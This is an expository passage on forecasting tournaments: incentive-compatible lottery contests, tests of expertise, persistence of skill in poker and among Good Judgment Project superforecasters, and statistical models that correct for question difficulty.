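Witkowski and colleagues looked for contests in which honesty is always the best strategy. They proved that no contest can make honesty strictly better than every alternative if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. Such a contest has a finite number of possible winners, but a forecaster can state infinitely many probabilities, so some small lies won't change who wins.

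Their solution is to award the prize by lottery. If there are n contestants and one event, each contestant's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others),

where the score is 1 minus the Brier score. Contestants can't affect the others' scores, so they maximise their chance of winning by maximising their own expected score, and with a proper scoring rule that means being honest. In the example with beliefs of 80% and 90%, the first forecaster now expects a 50.5% chance of winning if she is honest and 49.4% if she says 95%.

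For several events, the organiser can average these chances over all of them and hold one draw. This gives contestants an incentive to report honestly even if the events are related, but it makes the prize depend almost entirely on luck. With n contestants, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n. In Aldous's field of 300, a perfect forecaster's chance would be only about 3% higher than an equal share of 1 in 300.

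A second version holds a separate lottery for each event, with one point as the prize, and the contestant with the most points wins. Honesty remains the best strategy as long as contestants believe the events are independent. If they are, the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches certainty as the number of events grows, but that number has to be very large. With 100 events and 300 contestants, there are only 100 points to win, so at least 200 contestants get none.

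An organiser could award the money by lottery and still publish the scores as evidence about skill. However, Sempere and Lawsen point out that a high rank can be worth more to a forecaster than the prize. If employers recruit from the published ranking, contestants again have a reason to exaggerate their forecasts.

### How many events it takes to find a near-best forecaster

If the best forecasters are nearly equal, an organiser may be content with any of them. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) therefore ask, in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, how many independent events a contest needs to select someone whose mean squared error is within ε of the best contestant's. They measure this error against the events' true probabilities, so it doesn't depend on the outcomes.

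If everyone is honest, choosing the highest score works with probability at least 1 − δ after

2 ln(n/δ) / ε²

events. The number of contestants appears only inside a logarithm, so a larger field needs surprisingly few extra events. For a 95% chance of success, going from 300 contestants to 3,000 raises the requirement by only about a quarter. Frongillo and colleagues also prove that no method can do fundamentally better, even one that knows what every contestant really believes.

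The point-per-event lottery needs far more events to identify the best forecaster. In the proof, one contestant is always right and all the others are always wrong, but with n contestants, the good forecaster has only a 2/n chance of winning each point, while each of the others has a chance slightly below 1/n. With many contestants and few events, one of the bad forecasters will probably win more points than the good one by luck.

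As an alternative, they suggest drawing the winner at random with chances proportional to e^(η × total score), where η is a small number that the organiser chooses. Because η is small, no single question changes a contestant's chance of winning very much, so contestants have almost no incentive to exaggerate. A forecast more than 4η away from a contestant's real belief is always a worse choice than a more honest one, provided that contestants don't revise their beliefs in light of each other's forecasts.

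For 300 contestants, ε = 0.1 and a 95% chance of success, their formulas give these numbers of events.

| Method | Events that guarantee success |
|---|---|
| Highest score, if everyone is honest | about 1,740 |
| Random draw weighted by total score | about 188,000 |
| One lottery point per event | about 1.5 million |

Frongillo and colleagues conclude that strategic behaviour does no harm "up to constant factors", but here the constant factor is about 100. In a 100-question tournament with the value of η used for the second row, a perfect forecaster would be only about 2% more likely to win than someone with an error of 0.30.

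An ε of 0.1 is also very lenient. In Aldous's first field, where errors run from 0 to 0.3, all 300 contestants would count as near-best. Lowering ε to 0.01 multiplies every number in the table by 100.

These guarantees cover the worst case, including contestants who forecast 0% or 100% on every question, and ordinary tournaments need far fewer questions. If all true probabilities are 50%, a perfect forecaster needs about 270 questions to have a 95% chance of beating a single rival whose forecasts are ten percentage points off. Against 299 such rivals with independent errors, the forecaster needs about 1,300 questions for the same chance of beating them all, which is still 13 times as many as in Aldous's tournaments.

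### Testing an expert without rivals

Giving each forecaster a separate test with a fixed pass mark does not solve the problem of large fields. A fair test should almost never fail someone who knows the true probabilities, but such a test can also pass someone who knows nothing. On 100 independent questions with a pass mark of 0.27 on the average Brier score, an expert who knows the true probabilities would pass more than 99% of the time. But someone who knows nothing can answer 50% to every question, score 0.25 and always pass. A pass mark strict enough to fail that person would also fail real experts when the events were hard to predict.

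Alvaro Sandroni (2003), in *The Reproducible Properties of Correct Forecasts*, proved that more sophisticated tests have the same weakness. If a test uses a finite number of events, and someone who states the true probabilities would pass it at least 99% of the time, an ignorant forecaster can also pass it at least 99% of the time, however the events turn out.

The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. If nature had to reveal the true probabilities first, the forecaster could copy them and pass. The minimax theorem, a basic result of game theory, implies that the forecaster can do equally well without seeing the probabilities if they can choose their forecasts at random. This requires that the forecaster know the test in advance and that the tester not rule out any pattern of events beforehand. The theorem shows that a suitable strategy exists, but it might be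 very hard to calculate in practice.

Tests that compare experts partly escape this result. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, consider two experts, one of whom knows the true probabilities. Their test compares the probabilities that each expert gave to what actually happened, multiplied together over all the events. If the informed expert says *p* about an event and the other says *r*, the ratio of the uninformed expert's product to the informed expert's changes by a factor of r/p if the event happens and (1 − r)/(1 − p) if it doesn't. The expected factor is

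p × r/p + (1 − p) × (1 − r)/(1 − p) = 1.

The ratio starts at 1 and can't be negative, so if its average stays at 1, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This holds for any strategy the uninformed expert uses, including a random one. The informed expert will eventually be far ahead unless the two experts' forecasts are nearly always close.

A large field also weakens this protection. With 299 uninformed rivals, the chance that any of them gets ahead of the informed expert by a factor of about 6,000 is at most the same 5%. The required lead grows in proportion to the number of rivals, but leads multiply from one event to the next, so the number of events needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rivals.

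Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, use a different comparison. For example, their test takes all the occasions when one expert said about 70% and another said about 40%, and checks how often the event happened. An expert who knows the true probabilities will pass no matter what the others say. Ignorant experts will fail for all but a set of possible true probabilities that is small in the topological sense, which doesn't mean the exceptions are unlikely.

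Both guarantees hold only if one of the experts knows the true probabilities. In a real tournament, where every contestant is imperfect, neither ensures that the test will pick the best one. Feinberg and Stewart's test also assumes an unlimited supply of events. Sorting two experts' forecasts into ten bands each would give 100 combinations to check, so a 100-question tournament would provide an average of one event per combination.

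## Whether good forecasters stay good from year to year

A repeat-performance test checks whether a ranking is mostly luck by comparing how people rank on one set of tasks with how the same people do on a new set. If the ranking holds up, it probably reflects something lasting about the people, though not necessarily their ability.

### 456 million poker results

Poker illustrates the test well because its players produce far more results than forecasters do. For *Beyond Chance?*, Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder (2014) bought records from a major online poker site covering October 2009 to September 2010. The records contain 76.9 million hands (deals of the cards) with about six players in each, or 456 million individual results. The researchers measured winnings in big blinds, the compulsory bet that sets the stakes at a table, and added back the site's commission.

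One poker study ranked the 36,570 people who had played at least 1,000 hands in the first six months, then compared their results over the next six. With each group's hands pooled, the top tenth won 5.1 big blinds per 100 hands in the second period, while the bottom tenth lost 5.9. A game of pure chance would not produce a lasting gap like that.

Individual players were much less predictable. The correlation between a player's rank in the first half-year and in the second was only 0.07 to 0.10, depending on the stakes. Of the players in the top tenth in the first half-year who kept playing, 13.6% finished in the top tenth again and 12.3% fell to the bottom tenth. People who play few hands or take big risks tend to have very high or very low averages.

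Potter van Loon and colleagues therefore tried a second ranking that divided each player's average winnings by its standard error. This gives more credit for a good average over many hands. Under this ranking, 20.7% of the top tenth stayed there and 5.4% fell to the bottom. Of the top 1%, 11.4% stayed there.

The same data can show weak persistence for individual players and strong persistence for groups of them. Early results explained between 2% and 5% of the variation in individual players' later results. When the researchers sorted the players into 100 groups by early performance and pooled each group's hands, early results explained 67% or 80% of the variation between groups, depending on the measure. The average group had played about 2.1 million hands in the first period, enough for nearly all the luck to cancel out. A strong pattern among groups is therefore weak evidence that any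 one player will repeat a good result.

A low correlation can mean that results are noisy or that people's abilities change. Potter van Loon and colleagues could separate these explanations because they had records of how much each poker player's winnings varied from hand to hand, which let them estimate the noise in each average. After they corrected for this noise, they found that abilities had hardly changed. A player who was truly ten big blinds better than another in one batch of hands was about nine to eleven better in the next.

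For this last calculation they compared batches of equal size, to deal with a problem that also occurs in other contests. Players who run out of money have to stop while their average is still bad, whereas lucky players can carry on. Someone with little money to play with may therefore have a poor average in both periods without being a worse player. Players' results still persisted when the batches were equal, though in one of these tests early results explained only about 0.5% of the variation in later ones.

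To find out how long skill takes to show, the researchers took the best and worst 1% of players from the first half-year and randomly sampled hands that each group played in the second half-year.

| Hands drawn for each side | How often the better group was ahead |
|---|---|
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 71% |
| 10,000 | 96% |

In the poker study, skill is said to outweigh chance once the better side is ahead 75% of the time. If skill decides a fraction π of the comparisons and a coin toss decides the rest, the better side wins π + (1 − π)/2 of them, which is 75% when π is one half. The better side reached 75% after 1,471 hands, or about 19 to 25 hours at one table. The number of hands depends on which players are compared, and it was 6,512 for the top and bottom tenths.

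These results follow the square-root rule for averages. The best and worst 1% of players differed in skill by about 0.21 big blinds per hand. Calculating backwards from the table, we find that luck typically changed the difference on a single hand by about 12 big blinds, nearly 60 times as much. For MacKay's forecaster who is always ten points off, luck was ten times as large as the difference in skill.

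Poker tournaments show persistence too. Rachel Croson, Peter Fishman and Devin Pope (2008), whose work Potter van Loon and colleagues summarise, took players who had finished in the top 18 of a high-stakes tournament and looked at how they did when they next reached the last 18 of a major one. For comparison, they ran a similar analysis of professional golf, which is plainly a game of skill. Earlier finishes predicted later ones, and the differences in skill among the poker players were about as large as those among the golfers. But the analysis covers only people who reached the last 18 more than once, so it leaves out everyone who did so once and never again.

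### Sixty superforecasters

The Good Judgment Project ran the best-known repeat test in forecasting. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two seasons. The first began in September 2011, and the project randomly assigned its 2,246 participants to twelve conditions. Some received training in probability, some worked in teams, and some traded in prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens.

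After the first season, in which 85 questions closed, the researchers took the best five people from each condition. They called these 60 people superforecasters and put them in five teams of twelve for the second season, in which 114 questions closed. Accounts of the project usually call them the top 2%, but they were 2.7% of the people who started.

Choosing five people from every condition was sensible, because otherwise people given training or teammates would have taken most of the places. It also meant that the researchers selected people on different measures, since the project ranked market traders by their earnings and everyone else by Brier score (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023, *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*). Three of the twelve conditions were markets, so 15 of the 60 people must have been chosen for their trading earnings.

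A single event could disrupt the first-season scores. One question asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20% and gradually lowered their estimates. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged 0.72 on this question on the 0-to-1 Brier scale, worse than the 0.655 of untrained people working alone. Over the whole season, though, teams and training both improved accuracy.

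The superforecasters beat every other group by a wide margin in the second season. The table gives average Brier scores, converted to the 0-to-1 scale, for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Group in the second season | Forecasts made in the first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, no training | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Individuals, trained | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
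| Ordinary teams, no training | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Ordinary teams, trained | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Mellers and colleagues found no evidence of regression to the mean. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015), by the project's researchers, reports the same for the following season, saying that superforecasters defied the expected regression two years in a row. Over all four years of the tournament, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead, according to Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015), as summarised in Kokotajlo's *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019).

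The project also scored each forecaster separately on questions grouped by region, by format and by how long they stayed open. People who did well on one kind of question tended to do well on the others, and a single underlying factor accounted for a large part of the differences between forecasters. Their success therefore did not come from a lucky choice of subject, since an advantage that came only from having lived in one of the countries would not show this pattern.

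Superforecasters are not necessarily a separate kind of person. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) points out that the researchers gave that name to the top sixty forecasters. Some people will always be in the top 2%, whether or not there is a gap between them and the next 2%.

### Who came back and what they answered

A repeat test can only follow people who take part twice. Mellers and colleagues report that 3% of participants dropped out during the second season, but many more had left between seasons. Of the 1,648 people who started the second season, about 1,420 (86%) had taken part before. They made up 63% of those who started the first season.

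Forecasters who quit can skew the result in either direction. If the worst forecasters leave, those who remain are more alike, which lowers the correlation between seasons. But the share of top forecasters who keep their place can look too high if those doing badly quit before they are scored. For example, if 10 of 60 superforecasters quit and 35 of the other 50 qualify again, the success rate is 70% among those who stayed but 58% among those originally chosen. Splitting a single season in two, as researchers did with the later Hybrid Forecasting Competition, leaves people less time to quit.

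Forecasters also chose which questions to answer. They needed 25 a year to get paid, and on average they answered 48 in the first season and 65 in the second. To stop people from gaining by picking easy questions, the project standardised the scores. As Atanasov and Himmelstein define it, the standardised score on a question is

(own Brier score − average score on that question) / standard deviation of scores on that question,

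where the average and standard deviation cover forecasters in the same condition. The project then averages the results over all the questions a person answered. Someone who picks an easy question now has to beat other people on it, and most of them will have found it easy too.

Scoring forecasters against the average on each question does not fully correct for differences in which questions they choose to answer. If only strong forecasters attempt a hard question, an equally strong forecaster gets only an average score for answering it. People who answer only when they know the subject well can also beat the average without being better forecasters in general. If they do this every year, their scores will be consistently good, and researchers who compare scores across years will mistake the habit for ability.

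A forecaster can also be lucky two seasons in a row if both cover similar world events. For example, people who tend to expect little change will score well twice if both years turn out quieter than anyone could reasonably have expected. Two consecutive seasons are therefore weaker evidence of skill than two seasons from very different periods, even if every question is new.

### Two figures that seem to disagree

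*Superforecasting*, as quoted by Kokotajlo, reports a correlation of 0.65 between performance in one year and the next across all forecasters. It also reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next.

The first is an estimate of reliability. If only ability carried over between years, about 65% of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between people and 35% from luck and other changes. The 0.65 is far higher than the poker correlations, although each forecaster answered only dozens of questions. Kokotajlo suspects that it still understates how predictable accuracy is, because volunteers have children, fall ill or change jobs, and then stop following the news.

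The correlation may also be too high as a measure of ability. Most first-season forecasters whose condition still existed stayed in it for the second season, so any advantage from training or teammates generally carried over. Unless the correlation is calculated among people in the same condition, it reflects these differences in treatment as well as differences in ability.

The second figure concerns only the people at the top, and it is hard to reconcile with the first. Suppose that scores in each year follow a bell curve and the two years have a correlation of 0.65. People in the top 2% average 2.42 standard deviations above the mean in the year they are chosen. The next year their expected average is

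0.65 × 2.42 = 1.57,

so they should lose about a third of their lead. Only about 27% of them should finish in the top 2% again. For 70% to do so, the correlation would have to be about 0.95, which would leave almost no room for luck.

One possible explanation is that people could keep the title without finishing in the top 2% again. At a correlation of 0.65, about 46% of the original group should finish in the top 5% the next year, 64% in the top 10%, and 70% in roughly the top 12%. The two figures would therefore agree if the project renewed the title for everyone in roughly the top 12%. Kokotajlo, however, takes keeping the title to mean finishing in the top 2% again.

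The bell-curve model could also be wrong about people at the extremes. In the poker data, the highest correlation at any of the three stakes was about 0.15. Under the model, this implies that just under 3% of the top 1% should stay there, but 11.4% did. The second poker ranking gives especially high scores to good players who play very many hands, and players who play that much in one half-year probably do so in the next. A few very active forecasters could likewise have stayed at the top more reliably than the correlation for the whole crowd suggests. This effect would have to be very large to raise 27% to 70%.

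The superforecasters may also have improved. They would have to gain about 0.85 standard deviations on everyone else to cancel the expected regression to the mean. The group would then be as far above average as before, and about 59% of its members would be in the top 2% again. Reaching 70% would take a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations.

If the superforecasters really did not regress toward the mean, either they were much more consistent than other forecasters or something raised their scores after they were selected.

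### A title, better teammates and more effort

After selecting the 60 people, the researchers gave them the flattering title "superforecasters" and put them in teams with other top performers. The superforecasters then worked much harder than anyone else. In the second season they answered 95 questions on average, compared with 61 for members of ordinary teams, and made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* reports that they were also more likely than other groups to share news and question their teammates. Mellers and colleagues compare the effect of the elite teams to a "steroid injection".

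The researchers chose this arrangement deliberately. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) explain in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that the superforecasters should regress to the mean if their accuracy was mostly luck, whereas if it was mostly skill, they should stay good and might even improve in better company. The first prediction holds only if the better company does not help, since enough help could let even a group chosen largely by luck hold its position.

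The project's experiments show that such help improves accuracy. The project randomly assigned people to training and to ordinary teams, so differences between those groups can't be due to ability. Training that took less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. In the middle weeks of a question, trained people in ordinary teams scored 0.14, compared with 0.18 for trained people working alone. Comparing superforecasters with ordinary teams controls for the benefit of having teammates, but not for the benefit of having excellent teammates or of being called a superforecaster.

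A superforecaster in an online discussion, *Are “superforecasters” a real phenomenon?*, thinks that effort explains most of the gap between the best forecasters and weaker ones. Many weaker forecasters stopped forecasting and left their old estimates in place, while the best checked the news and revised theirs. The project averaged each person's score over all the days a question was open, so an abandoned forecast kept hurting that person's score. Superforecasters sometimes updated after the outcome was settled but before the question closed, which improved their scores without any foresight.

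But abandoned forecasts can't explain all of the superforecasters' lead. The second-season scores in the table cover only forecasts made within each period, and the superforecasters were already well ahead in the first week, at 0.125 against 0.19 or 0.20 for ordinary teams. They may have worked harder on those first forecasts too. Mellers and colleagues found that differences in timing and updating did not explain the benefits of training and of working in ordinary teams, but their check did not include the elite teams.

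In David Aldous's simulated tournaments the most accurate contestants never won, which is a reason to doubt that one season of 85 questions picked out the 60 best forecasters. The project's researchers conclude in their 2015 article that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created", and credit mental abilities and thinking styles, skills specific to forecasting, motivation, and a better working environment. The evidence supports both parts. The 0.65 correlation covers all forecasters, and only a small minority were on elite teams, so the persistence it measures can't come mainly from elite treatment. But we can't tell from the superforecasters' results alone how much of their lead they had before they got the title.

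### Select first, then randomise

A clean experiment would choose the top forecasters as the project did, then randomly assign half of them to receive the title and elite teammates while the rest carried on as before. The second group's scores the following year would show how much of the original lead lasted without this treatment, and the difference between the groups would show what the treatment added. An organiser with more forecasters could also give some only the title and others only the teammates, to measure their effects separately.

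At the start of the second season, the project randomly assigned forecasters from one discontinued condition to work alone or in teams, except those in the top 2%, who all went to the elite teams. Keeping half of its best forecasters off those teams would probably have made its forecasts less accurate in a tournament it was trying to win.

Sixty people, split into two groups of 30, would have been just about enough to detect a benefit large enough to cancel regression to the mean. If next year's scores within the selected group vary by about 0.8 standard deviations, as the bell-curve model implies, the difference between the two groups has a standard error of about 0.2. The experiment would then have 80% power to detect a benefit of about 0.57 standard deviations, less than the 0.85 needed to cancel regression. In practice the test would be weaker, because teammates influence each other and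 30 people make only two or three teams, though repeating it every season would help.

*Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) compares small crowds of elite forecasters in a prediction market with others who forecast in teams. Such a comparison can show which system suits top forecasters better, but not how they would have done if nobody had singled them out.

Without an experiment, the best comparison is between the forecasters who were selected and those who just missed selection. In the bell-curve model, the top 2% average 2.42 standard deviations above the mean and the next 2% average 1.89, a gap of 0.53. With a year-to-year correlation of 0.65 and no special treatment, the gap should shrink to about 0.35 the following year. If it grows, the special treatment is the likely reason.

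A contributor to *Are “superforecasters” a real phenomenon?* noticed that a published graph of the project's results shows a wide gap between superforecasters and "top-team individuals" in the second and third years, but not in the first, before the elite teams existed. If the researchers chose both groups by their first-year scores, this would be strong evidence that the elite teams created much of the lead. If they chose the comparison group in some other way, such as by how its teams performed later, the gap could have opened for other reasons.

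## Separating a forecaster's ability from the difficulty of the questions

In the Good Judgment Project's second season, untrained people working alone scored about as well in the last week of a question as superforecaster teams did in the first week. Most tournaments let people wait to forecast until a question is nearly settled, when forecasting is easier.

Forecasting tournaments also let people choose their questions. *An IRT forecasting model* (Bo, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two financial analysts, one who forecasts the earnings of car makers and one who covers telecommunications. If the first has the better Brier score, the reason may only be that car makers are easier to predict. Comparing people only on questions they have all answered would be fair, but there are fewer such questions as more forecasters join, and these two analysts have none in common.

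### Three corrections

Himmelstein and colleagues compared three ways of correcting for difficulty. They first converted the Brier scores, because a few very bad forecasts can dominate an average of squared errors. For a yes-or-no question, the conversion turns the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. Compared with giving the outcome 50%, giving it 10% worsens the Brier score by 0.56, while giving it 90% improves the score by only 0.24. On the new scale, both differences are 1.28.

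The simplest correction is to standardise scores within each question, as the Good Judgment Project did with its Brier scores. This adjusts for the question's difficulty but not for when people made their forecasts. Two people who both give 80% to the outcome that occurs get the same standardised score, even if one did so three months before the other.

A hierarchical model corrects for both. It describes the accuracy of person *i* on question *j* as

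accuracy = m + uᵢ + vⱼ + cⱼ log(t) + error,

where *t* is the time left until the question resolves. The overall average is *m*, uᵢ is how much better than average the person is, vⱼ is how easy the question is, and cⱼ is how much accuracy on that question changes with the time remaining. A computer estimates all of these together from everyone's forecasts. The model is hierarchical because it treats people's abilities as draws from a bell curve, whose width it also estimates. It therefore pulls the estimate for someone with only a few forecasts towards the average, which allows for regression to the mean.

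The third correction, an item response model, also recognises that some questions reveal more about ability than others.

### The item response equation

Psychologists developed item response models for examinations. In a common version, the probability that a person answers a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ (theta) is the person's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong people from weak ones. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. With a discrimination of 1, someone one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance and someone one unit below has a 27% chance. With a discrimination of 3, the chances are 95% and 5%.

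Forecasts are probabilities rather than right or wrong answers, and questions get easier over time. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, in *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments* (2016), adapted the model to deal with both. Himmelstein and colleagues used their equation:

accuracy = b₀ⱼ + (b₁ⱼ − b₀ⱼ) e^(−b₂t) + λⱼθᵢ + error.

Its parts are:

- b₀ⱼ, the accuracy of an average forecaster on the question long before it resolves
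- b₁ⱼ, the accuracy of an average forecaster at the moment it resolves
- b₂, how quickly accuracy moves from the first value to the second, which is the same for every question
- λⱼ (lambda), how much ability matters on this question
- θᵢ, the person's ability, on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1
- the error, which includes luck and anything else the model leaves out.

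Suppose an average forecaster's accuracy on a question starts at 0, a probability of 50% on the eventual outcome, and ends at 1.5, a probability of 93%. The table shows typical forecasts when accuracy is halfway between 0 and 1.5.

| Forecaster's ability | Probability given to the outcome if λ is 0.5 | If λ is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 60% | 74% |
| 0 | 77% | 77% |
| 1 | 89% | 80% |

The second question says little about who is skilled, because strong and weak forecasters give nearly the same answer. Once the model's question parameters are known, the best estimate of a person's ability is

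θ = Σ(λⱼ/σⱼ²)(accuracy − expected accuracy) / (1 + Σλⱼ²/σⱼ²),

where the expected accuracy is that of an average forecaster at the same time and σⱼ is the typical size of the error on that question. If the errors are equally large, one question with a λ of 0.5 provides as much information as 25 questions with a λ of 0.1. The 1 in the denominator pulls the estimate towards the average. With λ at 0.5 and σ at 1, it halves the estimate for someone who has answered four questions but reduces it by only a tenth for someone who has answered 36.

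These models make assumptions that contestants can violate. Merkle and colleagues assume that a person's revised forecast is unrelated to their earlier one, once the model accounts for the person's ability and the question's changing difficulty. The model therefore treats someone who repeats the same mistaken view ten times as having made ten separate mistakes.

Comparing people who answered different questions also requires some overlap. The two financial analysts can be compared if other people cover both industries, or if a chain of shared questions connects them. Without such a connection, the model can't separate the analysts' ability from the difficulty of their questions unless it assumes that the two industries attract equally able people. Merkle and colleagues suggest giving newcomers practice questions that everyone else has already answered.

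Forecasters' ability can be estimated fairly well even when many answers are missing. Bo and colleagues used their own model to simulate 300 forecasters answering 157 questions. When everyone answered every question, the estimated abilities correlated 0.97 with the true ones. The correlation was still 0.88 when 80% of the answers were missing at random, and 0.85 when the gaps depended on people's ability. But the simulation did not include people who answer only when they know the subject, which is the kind of choice most likely to make an ordinary forecaster look skilled.

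### When the correction favours bold forecasters

Converting Brier scores to the bell-curve scale has a cost, because the new score is no longer proper. If an event has a true probability *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected score is

p × z(q) + (1 − p) × z(1 − q) = (2p − 1) × z(q),

where z(q) is the position of *q* on the bell curve. When *p* is above 50%, this keeps rising as *q* rises, so the forecaster would do best to say 100%.

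In the first section's football example, Ana gave a 90% chance and Ben a 60% chance to a win whose true probability was 60%. Ben had the better expected Brier score, but on the bell-curve scale, where higher is better, Ana averages 0.26 and Ben only 0.05. Contestants who are told that only their Brier scores count have no reason to exaggerate, but naturally bold forecasters will still get higher ability estimates if they favor the correct outcome more often than not.

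Participants ranked differently on estimated ability and Brier score when Merkle and colleagues applied their model to 241 very active participants in the Good Judgment Project. The person with the highest estimated ability often made extreme forecasts, while the person with the best average Brier score avoided extreme errors. The rank correlation between the two measures was only 0.43, with Brier scores reversed so that higher is better. Merkle and colleagues liked how the model treated bold forecasts, but acknowledged that its ability estimate is not a proper score.

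The ability estimate was nevertheless more consistent than Brier scores. Merkle and colleagues estimated the ability of a small group of people from ten forecasts each, then again from 66 other forecasts. The two estimates had an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for standardised Brier scores and 0.48 for ordinary ones. Some of that advantage may come from boldness, which is probably a lasting habit.

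Bo and colleagues built a model that is still based on the Brier score. It rounds each forecast to the nearest of six values, from 0% to 100%, and estimates a person's chance of getting each of the six possible Brier scores on a question. Its estimate of the person's ability depends on their Brier scores, weighted by each question's discrimination. A weighted sum of proper scores is still proper if the weights are fixed in advance, so bold forecasts no longer get extra credit.

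They then used data from the project's first three years to predict the Brier scores of 130 forecasters in the fourth. Their own model explained 39% of the variation, past Brier scores explained 37%, and the model from Merkle and colleagues explained 7%. Consistency is therefore not enough to show that a measure captures the intended ability. Past Brier scores did almost as well as the best model, perhaps because these forecasters had answered so many questions that differences in difficulty had largely averaged out. The 130 came from a group of 241, 38% of whom were superforecasters, so some of the persistence in scores may reflect the elite teams that superforecasters worked in.

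Bo and colleagues' model also helps identify questions that carry little information about ability. It fitted 22 of the 157 questions poorly, and those 22 had unusually low discrimination. The poorly fitted questions included 13 of the 32 that ended in a change from the status quo, but only 7 of the 120 that ended without one. When something surprising happens, good forecasters often do no better than bad ones, so giving such questions less weight removes some luck, but it could also hide a real weakness in people who always predict that nothing will change.

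### Comparing two halves of a season

Himmelstein and colleagues tested the three corrections in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which IARPA launched in 2017 as a follow-up to its first forecasting programme. IARPA randomly assigned volunteers to three research groups, so no group could benefit from attracting better forecasters. Volunteers still chose their own questions. Of the 1,939 people assigned to Himmelstein's group, 559 made forecasts, and the main analysis covers the 326 who made at least five. The season had 188 questions and ran from March to November 2018.

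The researchers estimated everyone's ability from the first 94 questions to resolve, then again from the other 94. The second season, in 2019, had 398 questions. That season, they did the same with 547 people they had recruited through an online job site and paid to make at least five forecasts in each weekly session.

| Method | Correlation between halves, volunteers | Correlation between halves, paid forecasters |
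|---|---|---|
| Standardised within questions | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Hierarchical model | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Item response model | 0.36 | 0.66 |

All these correlations are well above zero, so the results were not just luck. But half a season was not enough to rank the volunteers reliably. At a correlation of 0.40, about 60% of the variation in half-season scores came from luck and other things that did not carry over.

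### How long a tournament has to be

The Spearman-Brown formula shows how reliability grows when a test gets longer. Suppose lasting differences between people have a variance of *T* and luck has a variance of *E*, so reliability is r = T/(T + E). If the test becomes *k* times as long, averaging cuts the variance from luck to E/k. Reliability becomes T/(T + E/k), which is the same as

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

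If 94 questions give a reliability of 0.40, doubling the number to 188 raises it to 0.80/1.40, or about 0.57. Solving the formula for *k* shows that a reliability of 0.8 requires a tournament six times as long, with 564 questions.

| Questions in the tournament | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 35 | 0.20 |
| 94 | 0.40 |
| 188 | 0.57 |
| 376 | 0.73 |
| 564 | 0.80 |
| 1,269 | 0.90 |

These numbers count the questions on offer, but most volunteers answered few of them. The average was 14 out of 188, with a standard deviation of 26, so a few very active people pulled the average up. At that rate, the average person would answer about 42 questions in a tournament of 564. If everyone answered every question, the tournament could be much shorter without being less reliable.

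The paid forecasters answered 55 questions each on average, or about 27 in each half. Given their correlation of 0.60, the formula predicts a reliability of 0.8 after about 73 answered questions. However, the formula does not carry over exactly between groups. The paid forecasters answered 3.9 times as many questions as the volunteers, so the formula predicts that the hierarchical model's correlation would rise from 0.40 to 0.72, but it rose only to 0.60. The two seasons had different people and questions, and either could explain the gap.

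The formula also assumes that the extra questions resemble the old ones and that luck on one question is unrelated to luck on another, so adding related questions would help less than the table suggests.

### Test scores and track records

An organiser who can't wait for hundreds of questions to resolve could test people's reasoning instead. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) found that cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness all predicted accuracy among 743 participants in the Good Judgment Project. Himmelstein and colleagues asked how useful such tests remain once forecasters have a track record.

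Their volunteers spent an average of 51 minutes on 106 test items covering numerical reasoning, pattern recognition, thinking style and political knowledge. Intelligence correlated with accuracy at only about 0.2. The test results, together with age, gender and education, explained 14% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters, and education alone accounted for nearly half of that. Among the paid forecasters, few of whom had a degree, education did not help.

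After just 20 questions had resolved, past performance predicted future accuracy better than the tests did. Among the volunteers, however, the best single predictor was the number of forecasts someone had made, until more than 40 questions had resolved and past accuracy overtook it. Early in a tournament, effort can therefore predict future accuracy better than accuracy scores, which still contain a lot of luck. The paid forecasters all had to do similar amounts of work, and for them past accuracy was the best predictor from the start.

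The researchers then checked how well each kind of information predicted accuracy on a final set of questions that they had kept aside.

| Information used | Correlation with later accuracy, volunteers | Correlation with later accuracy, paid forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores only | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Past performance, standardised | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Past performance, hierarchical model | 0.36 | 0.55 |
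| Past performance, item response model | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Item response model and test scores | 0.39 | 0.54 |

Both models predicted later accuracy significantly better than simple standardising did, but the difference between the two models could be due to chance. The hierarchical model takes seconds to run, while the item response model can take an hour or more. Correcting for timing therefore seems worthwhile, but estimating each question's discrimination may not be. All the methods in this comparison use the bell-curve scale, so boldness may have raised the correlations. Adding test scores to a track record did not help.

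### What training and teamwork improve

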